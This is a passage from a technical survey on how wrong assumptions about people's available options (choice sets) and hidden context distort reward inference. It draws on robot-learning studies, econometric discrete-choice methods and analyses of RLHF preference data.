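Real people make mistakes, so Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people with various levels of $\beta$ on four tasks, each with a built-in limit on the person. In one, the person steered past lava towards a goal but could see only a short way ahead. In two others, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, there was a limit on how often the person could change the controls. In the last, three cars moved through an obstacle course simultaneously, but the person could steer only one at a time.

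They compared the same three methods as in their test with ten students. As a benchmark for how confident a learner should be, they added one that knew the true choice set. The learner that assumed every path was possible was overconfident, while the proposed method and the one that used only perturbed copies were too cautious. The proposed method inferred what the person wanted across the tasks, even though the demonstrations didn't fully achieve it.

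The ten students faced similar difficulties when they controlled a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. To drop rubbish in a bin, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle, but the joystick could change only the position of the arm's hand. When the students tried to stack a marker, the program added random movements, and when they carried the coffee across the table, the arm tilted the cup. Afterwards they rated each method on seven-point scales, such as whether they would trust the robot and use the method again. The differences in favour of the proposed method were statistically significant ($p < 0.01$).

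The students' tasks were all class B2 for a learner that assumed every path was possible, so a designer cannot use the results to decide what to assume when the best option is available to the person. The participants were university students with an average age of 22, but Jonnavittula and Losey designed the method with elderly and disabled users in mind. They add that someone has to tune its settings by hand, and that the right kinds of clumsier alternative may depend on the task.

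### Whether a larger set makes the learner more confident

The two groups' results on confidence also conflict. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if the person makes no errors and all candidate rewards start out equally likely, too large a set makes the learner overconfident because fewer candidates remain. In Freedman and colleagues' gridworld, the learner was on average overconfident when its set was too small (an entropy change of 0.256 in A1) and underconfident when it was too large (−0.256 in A2).

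The forum post *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* offers an intuition for the gridworld result. In A1, the robot becomes more certain because it sees the person choose the best option and has fewer other options to consider. A small example shows that this reasoning does not hold in general.

Suppose a person either likes or dislikes some feature, such as sweetness, and the learner initially gives the two possibilities equal probability. The options have feature values of 1, 0 and −1. The reward equals the feature value under "likes" and its negative under "dislikes". If $\beta = 1$ and the person chooses the option with value 1, the learner's probability for "likes" rises to 88%. If the learner leaves out the option with value −1, that probability rises to only 73%. This A1 error makes the learner underconfident.

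Leaving out a different option can instead make the learner overconfident. Suppose the actual options have values of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the person chooses the option with value 1. A learner that knows all three options reaches 68% confidence, but one that leaves out the option with value 0.9 reaches 73%. This is also an A1 error, with the same assumed set as before.

An approximation for small $\beta$ explains the difference. If the reward is a weight $w$ times a feature $\phi$, then

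$$\log P(c \mid w, C) \approx \beta\, w\, \big(\phi(c) - \bar{\phi}_C\big) - \log |C|$$

where $\bar{\phi}_C$ is the average feature value in the assumed set and $|C|$ is the number of options in it. The last term is the same for every candidate weight, so it has no effect on the learner's belief. What counts is how far the choice lies from the average option. That distance is 1 for the set with values 1, 0 and −1, it is 0.5 for the set with 1 and 0, and it is 0.37 for the set with 1, 0.9 and 0. The three confidence levels, 88%, 73% and 68%, follow the same order. Leaving out options that resemble the choice raises the learner's confidence, and leaving out options at the opposite extreme lowers it.

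Omitting a middling option from the learner's assumed set may change nothing. With only 1 and −1 in that set, the learner's confidence is 88%, the same as with all three options. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that people's choices reveal more when their real menu lacks a middling option, because they have to pick one side or the other.

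The number of options therefore does not determine whether a learner will be overconfident. Freedman and colleagues do not explain why A1 errors led to overconfidence on average in their gridworlds, and designers should not count on the same pattern elsewhere.

### Which advice applies when

A small set is easiest to justify when people probably cannot do what they want, as with an awkward joystick, or do not notice the best option. A large set then leads to B2 errors, and the robot mistakes the person's limits for their wishes. A large set is safer when people are skilled and know their options, and the designer is unsure only about which ones to list. The best option is then likely to be open to them, so most errors will be A2, and leaving out real options would waste evidence.

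The guarantee for small sets also depends on people making no mistakes. The café customer from earlier likes tea best, then coffee, then water. If she orders coffee by mistake, a learner that knows the full menu still gives her true tastes and the reverse order 50% each. A learner that has left water off the menu learns only that she chose coffee over tea, and it becomes 73% confident in the reverse. More orders would probably correct this, but a single choice can now lead the learner away from the true reward, which could not happen in the proof.

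A badly chosen small set can also produce error B3, in which the learner's set omits some of the person's real options and includes an attractive one that they lacked. A reasonable way to avoid this is to start from the person's own demonstrations and add only clumsier versions, as Jonnavittula and Losey do. Using a short list of ideal paths would be much riskier.

Leaving the choice set out of the formula does not help. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) considered a robot learning whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. The reward for "horizontal" is −5 at best, while the reward for "vertical" is never below −1.57. If the person holds the cup perfectly horizontal and $\beta = 1$, a robot using the correct denominator becomes 95% confident in "horizontal". Without the denominator, the robot compares the raw scores and gives "horizontal"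 a probability of only 3%. The robot can instead estimate the denominator from randomly sampled paths, but Hoegerman and Losey note that this assumes it knows which paths are possible.

Sagheb and Losey's later *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) introduced a method that copies demonstrations without inferring a reward, but allows for the possibility that the person meant to do something slightly different. The designer sets the margin for this difference, small for experts and large for beginners. A larger margin produces simpler behaviour that may stray further from what the person showed. In tests that included data from 20 human demonstrators, the method learned more effectively than existing ones. The designer still has to judge how skilled the teacher is, which is close to the original problem of guessing what the teacher could have done.

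For some tasks, the robot does not need to know the person's options. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied people who reach the right goal by a slow route because of the controls. Their robot learns only how close each situation is to the goal, based on how soon the demonstrator reached the goal from there. It then looks for faster routes, and estimates the value of unfamiliar situations from the familiar ones before and after them. A real arm using this method moved an object into place in 12 seconds, while a robot that copied the demonstrations took 100. The method relies on the goal being all that matters, because a robot rewarded only for progress towards the table would not be penalised for spilling the coffee on the way.

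Some evidence also suggests that making the choice model more accurate helps, whichever direction it errs in. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. However, the proof relies on a contrived example, and in experiments with several kinds of bias, the inferred reward steadily improved as the model came closer to how people behaved. The biases tested were not specifically errors about choice sets, and the goal-biased demonstrator shows that wrongly including a single path can do significant harm. Still, the results are a reason to find out what options people had instead of settling for a cautious guess.

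Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person when a choice looks odd. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a related approach in which the robot explains which parts of the task the demonstrations left unclear, and the person gives further demonstrations that cover them. The robot needs this help because demonstrations alone cannot show whether someone ignored part of a task because they did not care about it or because they were not paying attention. Both approaches require a person who can still respond, so they are not available to a learner that has only records of past choices, such as last year's shopping receipts.

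## What choices reveal when choice sets are unobserved

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases. The standard method, which Daniel McFadden set out in 1974, assumes that the researcher knows each person's choice set. In 1977 Charles Manski pointed out that researchers often don't.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a choice set may be unobserved. Sometimes the records are incomplete, as when a data set shows which college a student attended but not which ones offered a place. In other cases the choice set exists only in the person's mind. A researcher can be sure that a computer buyer did not know about every model on sale, but cannot observe which models the buyer did know about.

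### Two explanations for the same sales figures

Suppose a shop sells two products, A and B, and A makes up 70% of sales. The sales figures would be the same whether every customer considered both products and 70% preferred A, or every customer would have preferred B but 70% never noticed it.

Let $a$ be the share of customers who considered only A, $b$ the share who considered only B, and $p$ the share of the remaining customers who chose A. Then

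$$\text{sales share of A} = a + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

The equation has three unknowns, and the data give only one number. Any value of $p$ from 0 to 100% fits. If 70% of customers considered only A and the rest considered both, then $p$ is 0, and if 30% considered only B and the rest considered both, then $p$ is 100%. More sales data would estimate A's 70% share of sales more precisely but would not narrow the range for $p$.

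Researchers most often assume that everyone considered everything on sale, which makes $a$ and $b$ zero. Others collect more data. Barseghyan and colleagues list studies that used surveys of which coffee brands people had heard of, records of web browsing, and regular counts of the stock in vending machines. Others look for something that affects what people consider but not what they like. In a 2008 study of computer sales, Michelle Goeree assumed that advertising does this, which would be wrong if advertisements also made people like a computer more.

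### Estimating from a sample of the rejected alternatives

In 1978 McFadden solved a related problem, in which the researcher knows the choice set but it is too large to process. He was studying where people choose to live, and a household may have a vast number of options. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (Guevara, 2022) explains the solution and the conditions it needs.

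The researcher keeps the chosen alternative, draws a few of the rejected ones, and treats this sample $S$ as if it were the whole choice set. Let $\pi(S \mid i)$ be the probability of drawing $S$ when the person chose $i$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chosen member of $S$ is $i$ is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\pi(S \mid i)\, P(i \mid C_H)}{\sum_{j \in S} \pi(S \mid j)\, P(j \mid C_H)}$$

Under the Boltzmann formula, which economists call the logit model, all the probabilities $P(j \mid C_H)$ have the same denominator. It cancels, and with $\beta$ folded into the reward this leaves

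$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp\big(r(i) + \ln \pi(S \mid i)\big)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp\big(r(j) + \ln \pi(S \mid j)\big)}$$

The sum now covers only the few alternatives in the sample, and the $\ln \pi$ terms correct for how the researcher drew them. If $\pi(S \mid j)$ is the same for every $j$ in $S$, the correction cancels too. McFadden called this the uniform conditioning property, and it holds if the researcher draws a fixed number of rejected alternatives at random.

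The café customers order tea 67% of the time, coffee 24% and water 9%. If a researcher pairs each order with one of the two rejected drinks, picked at random, customers ordered coffee in 73% of the coffee-water pairs, which gives the correct reward gap of one point. But suppose the researcher always includes tea, and draws the second drink at random only when the customer ordered tea. Every coffee order then produces a tea-coffee pair, but only half of the tea orders do. Customers ordered tea in only 58% of these pairs, so without a correction for the sampling, the gap between tea and coffee appears to be 0.3 points instead of 1.

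The result also requires every alternative in $S$ to belong to the person's actual choice set. The denominator cancels because each alternative's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, but an alternative the person never considered has probability zero, however high its reward.

Suppose half the customers don't know that the café serves tea. Orders will then be 33% tea, 49% coffee and 18% water. A researcher who samples from all three drinks will find that customers chose tea in only 41% of its pairs with coffee, and will estimate tea's value as 0.4 points below coffee's when it is really one point above. Using the full menu would give the same wrong answer. McFadden's method therefore helps when a choice set is too large to process, but not when the researcher doesn't know what is in it.

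One way to stay inside the true choice set is to sample only from things the person has bought before. If a customer ordered coffee last week and her choice set has not changed, coffee must be in it. Gregory Crawford, Rachel Griffith and Alessandro Iaria developed this approach in a 2021 survey and stated that any subset of the true choice set would work. Guevara objects that this leaves out the sampling correction.

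The correction matters because people buy their favourites more often, so favourites are more likely to enter the sample. Suppose customers have one past order and one current order, one for tea and the other for coffee. Tea then coffee is as likely as coffee then tea, so the current order is tea half the time. Without the correction, the estimated preferences for the two drinks would be equal. Guevara shows that the correction becomes unnecessary as the number of past orders grows, as long as the customers' tastes, their choice sets and the drinks' attributes, such as price, stay the same, which is less likely over a longer history.

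### Bounds instead of a single answer

Another response is to report every answer that fits the data. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes how economists do this. They state their assumptions, then find the *sharp identification region*, which is the set of all parameter values that could have produced the observed data under those assumptions. They can then show how much each further assumption shrinks the region. In the two-product example, the region for $p$ runs from 0 to 100% until someone makes an assumption about what customers noticed.

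Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each person considered at least some known number of alternatives, $k$, which must be two or more. They do not assume anything about which alternatives people considered or how that relates to their tastes. If $N$ alternatives are on sale, each person failed to consider at most $N - k$ of them, and so must have chosen one of their $N - k + 1$ favourites. For any group of alternatives $K$, it follows that

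$$\text{share who chose from } K \;\le\; \text{share with at least one of their } N-k+1 \text{ favourites in } K$$

Suppose a café sells three drinks, every customer considers at least two, and 40% order water. Water must then be the first or second favourite of at least 40% of customers. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that a finite list of such inequalities captures everything the data and assumptions imply.

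With $k = 1$, the inequalities rule out nothing, since anyone might have considered only the product they bought. But a limit on how often this happens is enough to narrow down what customers prefer. In the two-product example, suppose each customer has at most a 20% chance of noticing only one product. Customers who prefer A then buy it at least 80% of the time, and those who prefer B buy A at most 20% of the time. For A to have 70% of sales, between 62.5% and 87.5% of customers must prefer it.

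Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to 111,890 American households that bought car insurance between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the part of any claim it would pay itself, of \$100, \$200, \$250, \$500 or \$1,000. Insurance with a lower deductible costs more, so choosing one suggests that a household dislikes risk. Earlier studies had assumed that households considered all five options, and had often found risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that each household considered at least three.

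They expressed average risk aversion as the amount someone would pay, on top of the expected loss, to avoid a 10% chance of losing \$1,000. Their range was \$62 to \$307. An earlier study of Israeli car insurance, by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, implied \$267, which is consistent with that range. But much lower risk aversion would also explain American households' choices, and at least a quarter of households could be almost indifferent to risk.

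More specific assumptions about choice sets gave much narrower ranges. When Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that households considered random sets of deductibles, with every set of a given size equally likely, the range was \$115 to \$117. When they gave each deductible its own probability of being considered, the range was \$211 to \$216. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one is wrong, and readers cannot tell from either range how much of its precision comes from the assumption. The data rejected the equal-probability model.

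The data also contain evidence that many households did not consider every option. At this company's prices, raising the deductible from \$100 to \$200 saved as much as raising it from \$200 to \$250. Suppose each step saves \$6. For a household that is indifferent to risk, \$200 is better than \$100 only if the chance of a claim is below 6%, and better than \$250 only if it is above 12%. No chance of a claim meets both conditions, so \$200 is never the best of the five options. The same was true for nearly all households at any reasonable level of risk aversion. Yet 15.2% of households chose \$200, more than chose \$100 and \$250 combined.

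Ordinary random error cannot explain this, because people would still choose better options more often than worse ones. Limited choice sets can explain it if the households that picked \$200 had not considered the better alternative. If we also assume that the number of options a household considers is unrelated to its risk aversion, at least 76% of households must have overlooked at least one option. But this figure depends on the model of how households value insurance. If some households chose \$200 because it sounded like a sensible amount, we would wrongly attribute their choice to a limited choice set.

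The bounds become less informative when people make more mistakes. Barseghyan and colleagues added random error to the households' valuations. Once its standard deviation reached half the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the data no longer ruled out that every household was indifferent to risk. The bounds also widen as $k$ falls relative to $N$. In simulations with 101 deductibles, a minimum of 10 gave much wider bounds than a minimum of 90.

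### Watching the same person choose repeatedly

A record of several choices by each person, which economists call panel data, can distinguish between some explanations that total sales cannot. Suppose again that A has 70% of sales. If every customer considers both products and picks A on a random 70% of trips, then over three trips 34% of customers will buy only A, 3% only B, and 63% both. If instead 70% consider only A and 30% consider only B, nobody will switch.

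Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, turned this idea into a general method. It recovers how common each choice set is and how people choose from it, and it allows people with different choice sets to have different tastes. The method needs at least three choices per person and makes four main assumptions:

- Each person's choice set stays the same throughout.
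- A person's choices are independent of each other, given their choice set and the circumstances the researcher has recorded.
- Every alternative in a choice set has some chance of being chosen.
- Different choice sets produce sufficiently distinct patterns of choice.

The last assumption holds if the record is long enough. With $N$ alternatives, $2N + 1$ choices per person are enough, whatever the choice sets are. With fewer choices, the researcher must assume that people have only a few different choice sets. Nested sets are one case that works. For example, someone with a car can reach every restaurant that a cyclist can, and a cyclist can reach every restaurant that a pedestrian can.

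The method's results depend heavily on the second and third assumptions. Suppose 70% of customers consider both products but always prefer A, and 30% consider both but always prefer B. Nobody switches, so the data look the same as if each customer had considered only one product. The method would infer that they had, because it assumes that people sometimes buy each product they consider. Aguiar and Kashaev also offer a version in which each choice can depend on the previous one, but it does not allow for permanent differences in taste among people with the same choice set. Even repeated choices therefore cannot settle the earlier peanut example.

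They applied the method to breakfast cereal purchases by 47,509 American households over three consecutive shopping trips each. They grouped the cereals into five brands: General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker, store brands and all others. Five brands allow 31 possible choice sets, but with only three trips the method can handle at most five of these in each local market.

According to their estimates, about 40% of households considered all five brands and about 16% considered only one. About 58% considered Quaker, compared with about 80% for the other brands. In the largest market, General Mills sold more than Kellogg overall, but households that considered all five brands bought slightly more Kellogg.

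The effect on estimated price sensitivity was larger. Under the usual assumption that everyone considers every brand, a 1% increase in Quaker's price in the largest market would reduce its sales by an estimated 2.4%. Allowing choice sets to differ lowered that estimate to 0.7%, and lowered Kellogg's from 2.0% to 1.1%. The estimate for the "all others" group hardly changed.

These estimates are less certain than they look. Aguiar and Kashaev calculated standard errors as though they knew the choice sets exactly, and left a fuller calculation to future work. They also tested the method on simulated data with five true choice sets. With 2,000 households, it identified all five correctly in 64% of runs in one set-up and 29% in another. With 50,000 households, those rates rose to 99.9% and 93.5%. The cereal data average only about 1,400 households per market.

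The households' choice sets also appeared related to their tastes. In the largest market, households that considered every brand except Quaker bought "other" brands 65% of the time, compared with 13% for those that considered all five. Such a relationship can mislead a researcher even when the choice sets are fully known.

### Menus that depend on a person's tastes

An online shop knows which products it displayed, but it may have chosen them to suit the customer. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) studies the resulting error. *Choice-set confounding* occurs when people's tastes differ and are related to the menus they see.

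In their example, a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a cat over a dog 75% of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog over a cat 75% of the time. Nobody chooses a fish. Cat people see a menu of cat and dog 75% of the time and a menu of cat, dog and fish the other 25%. Dog people see the two-animal menu 25% of the time and the three-animal menu 75% of the time.

Suppose 1,600 people each choose a pet from one of two menus. The two-pet menu goes to 300 cat people and 300 dog people, and half of them choose a dog. The three-pet menu, which adds a fish, goes to 100 cat people and 900 dog people, and 70% of them choose a dog. If everyone saw the same menu, 62.5% would choose a dog with or without the fish. The fish appears to make dogs more appealing only because dog people make up a larger share of the group that sees it.

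Observed choices from a menu match the population's average preferences if the menus do not depend on who is choosing, or if everyone has the same preferences. When neither condition holds, the choices can be arbitrarily misleading about those preferences. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that people who each follow the ordinary logit model can together produce any pattern of choices if the menus depend on the person in the right way.

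They adapted two methods from causal inference to correct the error. *Inverse probability weighting* gives more weight to people who saw a menu that was unusual for someone like them. In the pet example, each cat person who saw the two-pet menu counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 people, and each dog person who saw it counts as 1/0.25, or 4. The 300 cat people then count as 400 and the 300 dog people as 1,200, which are the correct proportions. With these weights, the share choosing a dog is 62.5%.

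Weighting requires the researcher to know the personal characteristics that determined the menus and correctly model how they did so. Every kind of person must also have some chance of seeing each menu. If cat people never saw the three-pet menu, weighting could not correct for their absence.

The other method, *regression*, includes people's characteristics in the reward function. It can recover the preferences of individuals as well as averages, but the recorded characteristics must account for all the relevant differences in taste. That requirement is usually harder to meet than explaining the menus. A website's program may choose which hotels to show a customer based on a few known facts, but those facts are unlikely to explain everything the customer likes.

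Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of confounding in two well-known surveys of how people in San Francisco travel to work and to the shops. Researchers had often used these data to test models of *context effects*, in which the other options available change how much someone likes a given option. But the people who prepared the data had worked out each traveller's options from personal details, including walking, for instance, only if the journey was under four miles.

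Allowing for context effects greatly improved the fit to both surveys when the model included no personal details ($p < 10^{-10}$). Once the model included them, the improvement was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.08$ for travel to work and $p = 0.36$ for shopping). The apparent context effects therefore probably came largely from differences between people who had different sets of options.

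Tomlinson and colleagues also analysed hotel bookings on Expedia, where the site's search results formed the menu. Weighting made customers appear much less sensitive to price. This is plausible, because people who are shown hotels that suit them can pick the cheapest, which makes price seem more important than it is. But the researchers had no data on what customers would have booked from a random selection of hotels, so they could not check the corrected estimates directly.

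When simulated menus depended more on people's tastes, several standard models predicted choices from similar menus better and choices from random menus worse. A researcher who tested a model only on more data from the same website could therefore mistake confounding for an improvement. Weighting improved the simpler models' predictions for random menus.

### What a reward learner could use

McFadden's sampling method suits a robot that learns from a person's demonstrations, because the choice sets are too large to list. The designer would need a way to generate paths that the person could have demonstrated, and to know the probability of generating each one. The person's earlier demonstrations are safe to include if their abilities have not changed. But with only a few earlier demonstrations, the robot would need Guevara's correction, or it could underestimate how strongly the person prefers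 one path to another.

Bounds are more useful for short menus. If someone reads at least three of five chatbot answers and picks the best one they read, it must be one of their three favourites of the five. If someone considers at least a thousand of a million possible paths, their choice is only guaranteed to be among their best 999,001. The designer also has to justify the minimum number of options assumed to be considered, and the robot needs a way to act when many rewards remain possible.

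Panel methods need records that identify who made each choice and show each person choosing from the same alternatives several times. A shopping assistant could collect such data from weekly orders. Most comparisons of chatbot answers would not meet this requirement, because an annotator usually sees different answers each time.

The corrections for confounding are most practical for a company that creates the menus. It could record which menu each user saw, what information about the user determined that menu, and how likely the menu was to be shown. It could also show some users random menus, so that every menu has a known chance of appearing. If old records lack this information, the company would have to guess how its system chose the menus.

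Even a fully recorded menu can leave out alternatives if people can reject everything on it. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference surveys* examines surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical products or buy nothing. Someone who chooses "no purchase" may be thinking of a real product that the survey did not mention. In the data it analysed, ignoring such products could noticeably bias estimates of how much people would benefit from the hypothetical ones. The proposed correction requires a list of the real alternatives, but not which one each person likes best. A reward learner that lets people answer "neither" would need similar information about their alternatives.

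## Hidden context: influences on a choice that the data leave out

Even a complete record of people's options leaves out other things that affect their choices, such as who was choosing and what they were asked to look for. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent this hidden context by writing a person's utility as $u(a, z)$, where $a$ is an alternative the learner can see and $z$ is everything relevant that it cannot see.

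In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. It asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather read something else, while the other 20% want the information. Here $z$ is family income. The reward model receives the question and answer but not the income, so the data show only that users prefer other content 80% of the time.

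In general, the learner observes an average over $z$:

$$p(a, b) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[O(a, b, z)\big], \qquad O(a, b, z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(a,z) > u(b,z) \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } u(a,z) = u(b,z) \\ 0 & \text{if } u(a,z) < u(b,z) \end{cases}$$

Apart from ties, $z$ fully determines the choice in $O$, so all the variation in the data comes from variation in $z$.

### Four sources of hidden context

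Differences between annotators are the most obvious source of hidden context. Companies usually train a single reward model on comparisons pooled from many people, so $z$ is the identity of the person who made each comparison.

The same person may also judge by different criteria at different times. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set combines comparisons in which annotators picked the more helpful response with others in which they picked the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the model trained on both. But on ordinary questions, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful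 response only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

A third source of hidden context is facts that the annotator knows but the data leave out. For instance, annotators may prefer different recipes in July and December, but the reward model isn't given the date.

Finally, people make errors of judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent these by setting $u(a, z) = \mu(a) + z(a)$, where $\mu(a)$ is the person's underlying utility and $z(a)$ is a random error, drawn afresh for each alternative. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older model of noisy choice. If they follow the slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution, it gives exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

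The Bradley–Terry loss treats all these sources as random error, but a designer would want to treat them differently. The reward should presumably reflect annotators' tastes but not their errors, while the designer should make the choice between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### When no Bradley–Terry model fits

People can be perfectly consistent and still produce pooled data that no Bradley–Terry model fits. Suppose 70% of the café's customers always rank tea above coffee and coffee above water, and the other 30% always rank them in reverse. In the pooled data, tea beats coffee, coffee beats water, and tea beats water, each 70% of the time.

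A 70% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. If tea is 0.85 above coffee and coffee is 0.85 above water, tea must be 1.69 above water, and the model predicts that tea will win 84% of the time. If customers compare each pair equally often, the best fit puts a gap of 0.58 between neighbouring drinks. The model then predicts 64% for the neighbouring pairs and 76% for tea against water, so all three predictions are wrong.

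Xing gives an exact test for this. If one option beats another with win rate $p$, the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are the reward gap that would reproduce that rate. A Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Going from tea to coffee to water and back to tea gives 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, so no Bradley–Terry model fits these comparisons.

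Majority preferences can even form a cycle. If three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. The average was 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was true and the only deviations came from sampling noise ($p = 0.008$). The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$). Xing had attention in mind as the cause, but notes that pooling votes from different people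 and prompts could also produce the pattern.

The misfit was small, and a Bradley–Terry model would predict these votes almost as well as a perfect model. But a good fit does not rule out hidden context. Suppose each person's utility for each response is a shared score plus a fixed personal amount, and the personal amounts follow a Gumbel distribution across the population. The pooled data will fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, even though nobody makes an error and people disagree on almost every comparison.

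### Treating an unnoticed option as hidden context

Which options a person noticed can be hidden context. Suppose 60% of peanut buyers notice only the flashy pack and 40% notice both packs. Everyone would prefer the plain pack if they compared the two, so those who notice both buy the plain one, and the flashy pack gets 60% of sales. A learner that treats each sale as a choice between the two packs will score the flashy pack $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points higher, although no buyer prefers it. It would score the plain pack higher only if more than half of buyers noticed that pack.

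We can express this as $u(a, z)$ by letting $z$ record which packs the buyer noticed and giving any unnoticed pack a utility so low that the buyer never chooses it. The formula for $p(a, b)$ then gives the correct 60%. The same method works for larger choice sets and for options that a person was unable to take, such as carrying the coffee level with an awkward joystick. Results about hidden context, including the theorem that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks alternatives by Borda score, therefore apply to overlooked options too.

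However, the translation changes what "utility" means. Suppose the plain pack is worth 2 to every buyer, so its average utility is 2, and the flashy pack is worth 0. The translation has to give the plain pack a negative utility for the 60% of buyers who missed it. If that utility is −1, the plain pack's average is 0.2, still higher than the flashy pack's, but if it is −5, the average is −2.2, which is lower. Both numbers produce the same sales, and neither reflects how much anyone likes peanuts. Averaging utility over hidden context therefore makes sense when people have different tastes, but not when $z$ is what they noticed.

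The translation also doesn't show whether the distribution of $z$ will stay the same. If the shop moves the plain pack to eye level, that distribution changes, so a reward learned from the old sales no longer predicts the new ones, even though shoppers' tastes would probably not change.

Some choice-set errors do not fit the translation. If a buyer considered and rejected a third pack that is missing from the learner's set, her rejection was evidence about her tastes. No value of $z$ can recover that evidence, because $u(a, z)$ covers only the alternatives the learner knows about.

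### Inattention by degrees

Annotators can also overlook the difference between two responses on the screen. In symbols, Xing's model of this, with its attention factor $\beta$ and default $\eta$, gives the log odds of choosing one response over another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after careful thought. Xing takes this form from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people study a choice only as far as the effort is worth it. In the theory, $\beta$ is one divided by the cost of information, so a difference that takes an hour of fact-checking to find has little effect on the choice.

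Overlooking a difference between two options affects the data differently from overlooking an option altogether. Buyers who overlook the plain peanuts all buy the other pack, which shifts sales towards that pack. Annotators who overlook an error in a response have no reason to favour either response, so without a default their choices move towards 50–50. A reward model will then rate a seriously flawed response as almost equal to a good one.

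Low attention also makes data much less informative. In the earlier example, with a subtle four-point error and an attention factor of 0.1, a majority vote would need about 67 comparisons to be right 95% of the time. With full attention, a single comparison would be right 98% of the time. Xing proves that when attention is low, the number of comparisons needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of the attention factor, so halving attention quadruples the number.

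Defaults can distort the learned reward without leaving any trace in the data. Suppose annotators pay equal attention to every pair but favour confident-sounding answers, so that each response $a$ gets a bonus $b(a)$ for its tone. The log odds of choosing $a$ over $a'$ are then $\beta\,(r(a) - r(a')) + b(a) - b(a')$, which a Bradley–Terry model with reward $\beta\, r + b$ fits perfectly. The data pass the loop test even though the learned reward partly measures tone.

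Xing suggests that response times could help to distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that annotators failed to see. In the supporting experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times carried some, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference affected the most sensitive person's log odds six times as much as the least sensitive person's. Response times may be less useful for chatbot answers, however, because someone who overlooks a false claim in a fluent answer may decide quickly and confidently.

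### How much disagreement is stable

A single reward model misrepresents some annotators if they disagree because their tastes differ. But if they disagree because they were not paying attention or had no opinion, there may be no preference to represent. Researchers have recently tried to find out which explanation is more common.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two data sets in which several people judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. They concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

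| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the annotators did not confirm them. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reason can usually find one there. We also can't tell from the percentages whether someone who chose the shorter answer would do so again. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's choice.

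Some disagreement could depend on whom a company hires. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Either a difference between experts and the public or ordinary error could produce this result. Leaving ties aside, if all four people independently picked the better response 82% of the time, the two groups would choose opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where each group agreed internally. The experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs, counting cases in which only one of them called a tie.

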